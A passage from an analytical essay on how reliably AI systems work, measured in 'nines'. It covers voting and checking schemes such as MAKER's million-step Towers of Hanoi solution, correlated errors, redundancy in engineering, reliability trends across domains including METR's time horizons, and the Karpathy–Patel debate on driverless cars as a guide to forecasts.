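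Some of these items have no clear answer, because Kohli deliberately included many on which human annotators disagreed. But the same pattern appears in law, where the answers should be more definite. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses.

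Varying the instructions between runs may not make a model's errors more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gave different runs different strategies for competition maths problems, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, and found that this did not help, but using a better model did.

### Checking answers and retrying

In the Colombian test, a perfect selector choosing among the 15 answers would have made a tenth as many errors as the vote. A reliable checker can make that selection. One correct run is then enough, as in pass@k, so if runs are independent and each is wrong 10% of the time, every extra run cuts errors tenfold. Cases that every run gets wrong still fail, but the system can refer them to a person instead of returning a wrong answer.

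Real checkers miss some errors. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, a checker passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the system retries until an answer passes. The final error rate is 0.11%, and the system needs an average of only 1.1 runs. If the checker passes 10% of wrong answers, the final error rate is 1.1%. The system therefore gains about as many nines of reliability as the checker has in catching wrong answers (two at 99%, one at 90%), and more retries can't add to that.

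A second language model checks results less reliably than a program that tests them. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. *DIANOIA* (2026) proves that errors in choosing between proposed answers can fall exponentially as reviewers are added. The proof assumes that the reviewers err independently and that running the proposed solutions exposes the wrong ones, and the paper calls its result an idealised bound.

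### MAKER's million steps

The most impressive result from voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), where a system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the run.

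MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, in three steps:

1. Each run handled one move. It received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position.
2. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong.
3. It kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

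If a run is right with probability *p* and there is one competing wrong answer, the error rate for a lead of *k* votes is

1 / (1 + (p/(1−p))^k)

GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong, which gives the following results.

| Lead required | Error rate per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
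| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A puzzle a thousand times longer would need a lead of only four. Voting until one answer has a set lead also takes fewer runs than a fixed-size vote, because it stops early on easy steps. For runs that are wrong 10% of the time, a lead of three takes 3.7 votes on average and has half the error rate of a fixed vote of seven. Each tenfold cut in errors takes about 1.3 more runs, compared with 4.5 for a fixed vote.

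The full solution took at least 3.1 million model runs. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the model they chose saved thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered. Cognizant (2025), the company that developed MAKER, reports that small models without extended reasoning gave the most reliability per dollar.

By the rule of three, a million moves without an error imply an error rate below about three in a million per move, or reliability above about 5.5 nines. This bound applies only to the voting system on one puzzle, whose moves all resemble each other.

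Errors in the puzzle were also unusually independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full solution, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, though discarding suspicious answers made this less common. One move needed 18 votes, and in sample wrong answers for that move, the model had read a stack of disks from the wrong end.

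### A puzzle where voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces have to swap places. It needs far fewer moves than the 20-disk puzzle, but some of those moves are much harder for the model. The table shows how often o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, solved the whole puzzle.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One run per move | Voting on each move | Voting with lookahead |
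| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting stopped working because o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few moves. It tended to leave out a piece when copying a long row of the same colour. The hardest step in a job can therefore matter more than the job's length.

Whenever the runs disagree, the lookahead version of the system has the model generate the next eight moves from both the current position and the one before it. This can reveal that a mistake leads to a contradiction. With 13 pieces per side, it used about 7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. The difficult moves were also largely different for different models, so mixing models might help more here than it did on the legal questions.

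### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) applies voting to office work, including checking invoices, sorting customer complaints and finding clauses in contracts. The name refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. The system splits a job into small actions and runs each one five times, using cheap models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Software groups the answers by meaning and counts the votes. If the vote is close, the system adds up to eight more runs.

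The paper reports that the error rate per action fell from 5% with a single run to 0.11% with five runs and 0.00034%, or 3.4 per million, with up to 13. It also reports that combining runs cost 80% less than using expensive reasoning models, and that running five copies in parallel took 47% longer than running one.

The reliability figures appear to be calculated rather than measured. The appendix derives them from the formula for independent votes, and the paper doesn't state how many actions were tested. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of 3.4 errors per million would take about 880,000 actions without a failure. The formula gives 1.0 per million for 13 votes, so 3.4 seems to be the target.

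Adding runs only when a vote is close could not reach that target if each answer can only be right or wrong. With independent errors at 5%, at least four of the first five runs would be wrong in about 30 cases per million, and the system would accept the wrong answer in those cases without adding runs.

The paper's evidence also suggests that errors were not independent. About 11% of votes were close. If that means at least two of the five runs disagreed with the rest, independent errors would make only about 2% of votes close. At the correlation of 0.08 that the paper gives between different model families, its formula for correlated errors allows an error rate of up to 0.4%, more than 1,000 times what it claims. That would still be a gain of 1.1 nines over a single run. The paper also states that the system can tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but the same formula puts the limit for 13 votes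 at about 0.00005.

### Work that is hard to split

Towers of Hanoi suits voting because the strategy is known in advance, each run needs only a short description of the current position, and every move has one right answer, so software can compare votes exactly. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a known strategy from insight, such as working out a plan, and acknowledge that MAKER's main experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment, they had models split up multiplication problems themselves. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem tested and 95% of the six-digit ones.

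Many real jobs lack these properties. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) gives the example of working out value-added tax. If an agent puts a product in the wrong category, the mistake can affect its later reasoning about the country, the tax rate and any exemptions. Voting on the rate can't correct this if every run starts from the wrong category.

Programming has automatic tests, but a whole task may still be too hard for a majority vote to get right. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), at least half of 30 AI workers failed on 23 of 55 coding tasks (42%), so a majority vote would have failed too. Patel and colleagues also exclude creative and subjective work, where no single answer is correct. Even when sorting complaints, the runs in one of their examples split 3–2 on whether a security problem was "critical" or "high".

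### Redundancy in aircraft and cars

Aircraft and car engineers who rely on backups face the same problem of shared failures. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both computers fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, which meets aviation's strictest limit of one failure in a billion hours. If 1% of failures affect both computers at once, the rate rises to about one in ten million hours, a hundred times the limit.

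Car safety standards give limited credit for backups. Lohn explains that engineers can build a function at the strictest safety level from two parts at a lower level if they ensure that the parts are properly independent. By his approximate figures, each part is allowed to fail once in ten million hours, and the combined function once in 100 million. The second part is thus credited with one tenfold cut in failures, although multiplying the two failure rates would give seven. These figures are only a rough guide because the levels also cover how engineers design and test the parts.

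Failures are less likely to be independent in software than in hardware. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical parts wear out independently, while separately written programs may contain design faults that make them fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 programs written separately from the same specification. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each program went through a million automated tests, and the results ruled out independent failures at the 99% confidence level. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) adds that the individual programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input far more often than expected.

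Writing several versions of a program used to be too expensive for most projects. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying it again because language models have made code cheap to write. Versions written by the same model may well share more faults than versions written by 27 programmers.

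## How the domains compare, and what carries over to general AI systems

The table shows the records from each domain. Each row covers the longest period with a usable series, and the years per nine are an average over that period.

| Domain | Failures counted | Period | Nines gained | Years per nine | Interruptions | Error floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | wrong labels per image | 1998–2020 | 0.9 | 24 | almost no progress 2003–2010 | 0.15% of test labels wrong |
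| Photographs (ImageNet) | top-5 errors per image | 2010–2017 | 1.1 | 6.4 | faster from 2012, slower after 2015 | unknown, perhaps 0.3% or more |
| Face matching | missed matches on the same visa photographs | 2002–2010 | 1.8 | 4.4 | none visible | not measured |
| Face search | right person not ranked first | 2010–2018 | 1.4 | about 6 | slow until 2013 | label mistakes, 0.18% in a newer set |
| Telephone speech | wrong words | 1995–2021 | 1.0 | 26 | near standstill 2000–2010 | about 2% |
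| Waymo test cars | disengagements per mile | 2016–2025 | 0.6 | 16 | worse in 2021 | precautionary takeovers |
| Waymo taxis | injury crashes relative to human drivers | 2023–2026 | −0.1 | no gain | flat throughout | crashes that other drivers cause |
| Tesla owners' cars | disengagements per hour | to 2025 | fitted trend only | 5.5 | none visible | takeovers by impatient owners |
| Questions of fact | wrong answers per question | 2025–2026 | 0.9 (Google), 0.3 (Anthropic) | 1.0 and 3.5 | two models each | not measured |
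| Agents on METR's software tasks | failures on a task of fixed length | 2025–2026 | 0.9–1.4 | 1.2–1.9 | none since 2025 | not measured |
| Agents on freelance projects | failures per project | 2025–2026 | 0.2 | 4.9 | two results | projects where a second freelancer would also fail |
| Agents on OpenAI's 2–4 hour research tasks | failures per task | March–October 2026 | 0.15 | 3.8 | too short to tell | impossible requests |

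The figures for METR's tasks are based on the rise in the 50% horizon from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months. They are given as a range because they depend on how success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer. METR's fitted trend is slightly faster, at 12 to 20 months per nine. For the last two rows, counting errors per step instead of per job gives about two years per nine.

The averages run from one year per nine to 26, so machine learning has no standard pace.

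### Steady and unsteady records

Only face matching improved at a nearly constant pace throughout its record, which has just three measurements. Progress on ImageNet was fairly steady from 2011 to 2015. The other long records include slow periods. Speech recognition improved at half its usual speed or less for a decade, and face search went from taking roughly 20 years for a tenfold cut in errors to taking under four.

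The fast stretches all came from deep neural networks, which revived speech recognition around 2011, transformed image classification in 2012 and took over face recognition between 2013 and 2018. Because one invention reached all three fields within a few years, these are not independent cases of progress speeding up. The long-run averages mostly reflect how many such inventions happened to fall inside each period.

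The table can't be used to rank the domains by difficulty, because the records start at different levels of reliability. Switchboard systems went from 0.4 nines to 1.4, ImageNet winners from 0.6 to 1.7, face matching from 0.7 to 2.5 and MNIST systems from 2.1 to 3.0. MNIST is the only one of these records that lies entirely above two nines, and it is also one of the slowest. That fits the view that later nines take longer, but it is weak evidence because it is a single record that ended at its error floor.

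The rows for images and speech also track the best system to date, so they can stall but never get worse. The Waymo rows track a single company, whose disengagement rate got worse when it changed vehicles. Some of the smoothness of benchmark records therefore comes from counting only record-setting results.

Most of the rows for general systems cover two years or less, which is too short to reveal a standstill like the one in speech, which lasted about ten years. No row includes what developers spent, so the rows can't be used to test Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work.

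### METR's comparison across domains

METR's longer trend, which goes back to 2019, covers only software and research tasks. In July 2025 METR checked whether other kinds of work followed a similar trend, using results that other people had already published. The method had four steps:

1. Choose nine existing benchmarks that have public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long each task takes a person. They include science questions, competition maths, programming, operating a computer and answering questions about videos.
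2. Lengthen the human times where people often fail. On OSWorld, a test of using a computer through its screen, people succeeded 72% of the time, so every task counts as 38% longer.
3. Estimate each model's 50% horizon with a logistic curve, allowing for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Where a benchmark publishes only one overall score, assume the slope of 0.6 found on METR's own tasks and search for the horizon that would produce that score.
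4. Keep only the models that beat every earlier horizon, and fit a trend to them.

METR tried the rough version of step 3 on its own tasks, where it knew the right answer. The resulting horizons were within a factor of two of the correct values, and usually within 25%.

In science, maths and software, time horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. If the hazard rate is constant, each tenfold cut in errors would take 7 to 20 months at that pace. Tesla's driving software improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months, so each tenfold cut would take about 5.5 years.

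As of March 2025, time horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is how long a 50-fold increase takes at one doubling every four months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may explain much of the weakness, since OSWorld's developers found them in more than 75% of the failures they examined. If nothing else was wrong in those cases, accurate clicking would have cut errors at least fourfold, a gain of at least 0.6 nines. Clicking explains less on WebArena, where horizons were also short even though a model can read a web page's underlying structure.

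METR found that the length of tasks models can complete half the time grew exponentially, or slightly faster, in every domain where it could measure this. If the chance of failure per unit of task time is constant, exponential growth means that each tenfold cut in errors takes the same amount of time. This is the broadest evidence for a steady pace in recent systems, but it doesn't cover tasks that models complete 99% of the time.

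#### Weak points in the comparison

METR warns that the choice of benchmarks may favour domains where progress is fast. Researchers may prefer to publish tests in areas where they expect models to improve soon, and benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mainly on skills these benchmarks don't test. METR had very little data on domains with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether they catch up or stagnate.

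Driving was the only domain in the study that METR measured in everyday use. Its slow pace might come from driving itself or from the difference between real use and benchmarks, and we can't tell which from one case. OpenAI's research tasks are a second case from real use. Their pace of about two years per nine, counted per step, is slower than the pace on the benchmarks but much faster than Tesla's.

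Many of the human times are rough estimates. For one maths benchmark, a METR researcher attempted 28 problems and used his own times. For a programming benchmark, he estimated the times from memory, based on how long similar problems had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews.

A horizon is also meaningful only where longer tasks are harder for models. METR tested a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions about videos and found little or no link between its success and the length of the relevant footage. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the link between length and difficulty faded as models approached the top of the scale. METR listed faulty answers in the test as one possible reason. Forecasters most need to convert horizons to nines when reliability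 is above 90%, so it is a problem if length stops mattering there.

METR wanted to add MNIST and ImageNet to establish a trend over a longer period. Including them would have been a much stronger test of the finding of steady growth, because both had periods of slow progress.

#### Results since 2025

METR still describes the pattern as similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

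But the pace for general systems has changed at least once. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in time horizons on software tasks at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the time needed for each tenfold cut in errors fell from about two years to about one.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI looked for such a change in four measures of progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well they predicted results over the following six months. For three of the four measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. METR's 50% horizon, plotted on a logarithmic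 scale, was one of the three measures.

The fourth measure, which came from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests progress did not speed up there because developers had not trained models for such restricted conditions, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover maths and programming, where software can check the answers.

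METR's own update in November 2026 found a similar divide, and Newsroom America reports that models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. General systems therefore seem to resemble speech and face recognition in that a new method changed the pace of improvement. How far the change extends beyond work that can be checked is unclear.

### The argument from driverless cars

Karpathy's forecast that agents need about a decade is based partly on his years at Tesla. In the interview, Patel questioned whether that experience applies to language models. The two disagreed about some steps of the argument much more than others.

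#### Rare failures and what models already know

Karpathy expects general systems to meet the same long run of rare failures as driverless cars. Tests of language models have found such failures. For example, one model kept getting a particular multiplication wrong.

Patel objects that rare failures were only part of what slowed the development of driverless cars. The teams first had to build reliable perception and enough common sense for a car to cope with something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving it down the road. Language models that also handle images already have much of this. Deploying one in a new field might be like taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

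Karpathy replied that he wasn't sure how much comes without extra work, because current models still make many mistakes and have gaps that somebody has to fill. He also conceded to Patel that a system built for one task may be harder to make in some ways, since its abilities don't come from a larger project that developers are pursuing anyway.

Waymo's record somewhat supports the comparison with a new city, since its injury-crash rate is only 0.1 nines worse in Los Angeles than in San Francisco. But Waymo prepares for each city, which includes mapping its roads.

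The evidence on perception is less favourable to Patel. On ImageNet photographs with one undisputed label, GPT-5.4 made about six times as many errors as the best narrow system, a difference of 0.8 nines. Many of those errors may come from mixing up the names of similar breeds and species, which matters little in most jobs. Still, a model can clearly have broad visual understanding without being as reliable as a specialist system.

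#### The cost of a mistake

Karpathy thinks self-driving cars took so long partly because failures can injure people. He thinks failures in serious software can also do great harm, since one security flaw can expose the personal data of millions. Agents can be useful much earlier in casual programming, where failures don't have such severe consequences.

Patel pointed out that a coding agent writes code constantly, so it would get through seven years' worth of human work much sooner than a person would. He was responding to the usual argument that few coding agents would have to be as reliable as a human driver, who makes a mistake only about once every seven years. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person and makes one disastrous mistake per seven years of human work, the mistake comes after about eight months. The agent would need one more nine of reliability than the person to make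 such a mistake only once every seven calendar years, and a thousand copies would need four more nines than the person to make only one between them in that time.

Developers can test code before they release it and often withdraw it afterwards, but a collision can't be undone. Driverless cars do have remote human helpers, though, and Karpathy noted that companies have partly moved the person out of sight instead of eliminating the job.

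#### The range of tasks

Karpathy called driving one of the thousands of things that people do, and said that software engineering has more "surface area". A wider range of tasks makes the problem larger only if each kind of task needs its own fixes. If a better model makes fewer errors at everything, the range matters much less.

METR's comparison suggests that improvements spread between subjects. Horizons in science, maths and programming grew at broadly similar rates, which would be surprising if developers had to fix each subject separately. WeirdML and the tests of judgment suggest this has limits, because progress there has been slower or harder to see. Karpathy's point therefore seems strongest for work that no program can score, and weakest for work that a program can check, where one training method has helped with many subjects.

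#### Cheap copies

Patel also objected that a company has to build a car for each additional robotaxi, while an AI company can start another copy of a model for little money. Driving software has to react at once, which limits the size of its models, but most office work doesn't require such fast responses. Karpathy largely agreed. He said digital things are "a million times easier" than anything in the physical world, but expected speed to matter once companies serve models on a huge scale. He also expected the law, insurance and public attitudes to slow adoption, and wondered what the AI equivalent would be of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars.

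The ease of copying AI systems could speed up reliability gains as well as the spread of a finished product, because engineers find rare failures through use. Under the power law for reliability growth, each further tenfold cut in errors takes a large multiple of the test time so far. A car company has to build up those hours by driving, while an AI developer can run thousands of tests at once. However, a test helps only if somebody notices the failure, and a subtle mistake in a long report is harder to spot than a collision and may go unnoticed for months.

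#### Developments since the interview

Karpathy changed his mind about agents soon after he spoke to Patel. In October 2025 he said they didn't work. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December (The Decoder, *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*). By February he considered them reliable (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

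This weakens his forecast of a decade more than his view of the nines, because the forecast started from a low opinion of the agents then available. He still advised people to watch agents closely on code that matters, and compared their errors to those of a slightly hasty junior developer. Someone who reviews all the output can benefit from an agent with barely one nine of reliability.

AI systems also help build their successors, unlike Tesla's driving software. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation, published in November 2026, which estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

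Others give AI less of the credit. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. But if AI is doing a growing share of the work, each tenfold cut in errors could take less time than the last, even if Karpathy is exactly right that each takes the same amount of work. Predictions for general AI systems based on the pace of self-driving would then be too slow.

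### Progress at 90% and at 99.9%

Demonstrations show what a system can do some of the time. The most impressive tasks a system can do with 90% reliability may advance faster than those it can do with 99.9%. If so, people who judge progress by demonstrations would overestimate both what systems can do reliably and how quickly that is improving. It is also easy to choose demonstration tasks that the system happens to be good at.

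The difference matters most when software runs unattended. A script that chains ten tools, each 90% reliable, works 35% of the time if failures are independent. With tools that are 99.9% reliable, it works 99% of the time. A tool that fails often can still be useful if software detects the failures and a person handles them, but someone then has to be available, even if interruptions are only occasional.

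The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon but an 80% horizon no better than that of older models, though much of that gap may have been noise. Across METR's data, the two horizons have grown at almost the same rate.

Even if the 90% and 99.9% horizons grow at the same rate, an agent would reach 99.9% reliability on a task long after it reaches 90%. With a constant hazard rate, the 90% horizon is about 105 times the 99.9% horizon. The 99.9% horizon would need 6.7 doublings to reach today's 90% horizon, which would take about two years at the current pace. If the hazard rate falls during a task, with a Weibull shape of 0.7, the delay is nearly three years. Nobody has measured a 99.9% horizon, so it could be growing more slowly than the others.

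### Forecasts for going from 80% to 99.9%

The choice of pace can change a forecast by more than ten years. Suppose an agent completes some task 80% of the time and a buyer needs 99.9%. Its error rate must fall 200-fold, from 20% to 0.1%, or 2.3 nines. With a constant hazard rate, this takes 7.8 doublings of the time horizon. The table applies several of the measured paces, starting in December 2026.

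| Source of the pace | Time per nine | Wait for 99.9% | Year reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's current trend, constant hazard | 12 months | 2.3 years | 2029 |
| METR's current trend, Weibull shape 0.6 | 20 months | 3.9 years | 2030 |
| METR's first trend, constant hazard | 23 months | 4.5 years | 2031 |
| OpenAI's research tasks, errors per step | 25 months | 4.9 years | 2031 |
| Face matching, 2002–2010 | 4.4 years | 10 years | 2037 |
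| Tesla owners' records | 5.5 years | 13 years | about 2040 |

Face matching is the only domain here with measurements across most of the same range. Its reliability rose from 80% to 99.7% in eight years. The other rows are extrapolations from progress at lower reliability, from a fitted trend, or from progress on a different kind of failure.

Uncertainty about METR's measurements matters much less than the choice of row. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would move the first forecast by less than three months. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about four months of progress. An untested possibility is that METR's more skilled testers attempted the harder tasks, which could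 bias the doubling time.

The dates in the table depend on the starting point as well as the pace of improvement. Assuming a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours on METR's tasks would have an 80% horizon of nearly nine hours. Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI is 16 minutes. The first row of the table could therefore mean 99.9% reliability in 2029 on self-contained software tasks that take a person a full working day, or only on quarter-hour pieces of a researcher's ordinary work. Reaching that level on day-long real work would take about five more doublings, which would add a year and a half at METR's current pace and more than eight years at Tesla's.

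Impossible requests would make it take longer to reach 99.9% reliability overall. If they made up 0.05% of all requests, the agent would need another 0.3 nines of reliability on the rest.

A good checker could considerably shorten the wait for 99.9% reliability. Suppose software passes every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each try can then reach an error rate of 0.25% by retrying until an answer passes, which leaves 0.4 nines to gain. At 12 months per nine, that would take about five months instead of 28. For work that nobody can check automatically, the model has to gain all 2.3 nines itself, and a buyer would need another way to confirm that it had. By the rule of three, that takes about 3,000 different tasks without a failure. If each task takes a person nine hours, one person would need about 13 years to do them all once to establish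 the human times.
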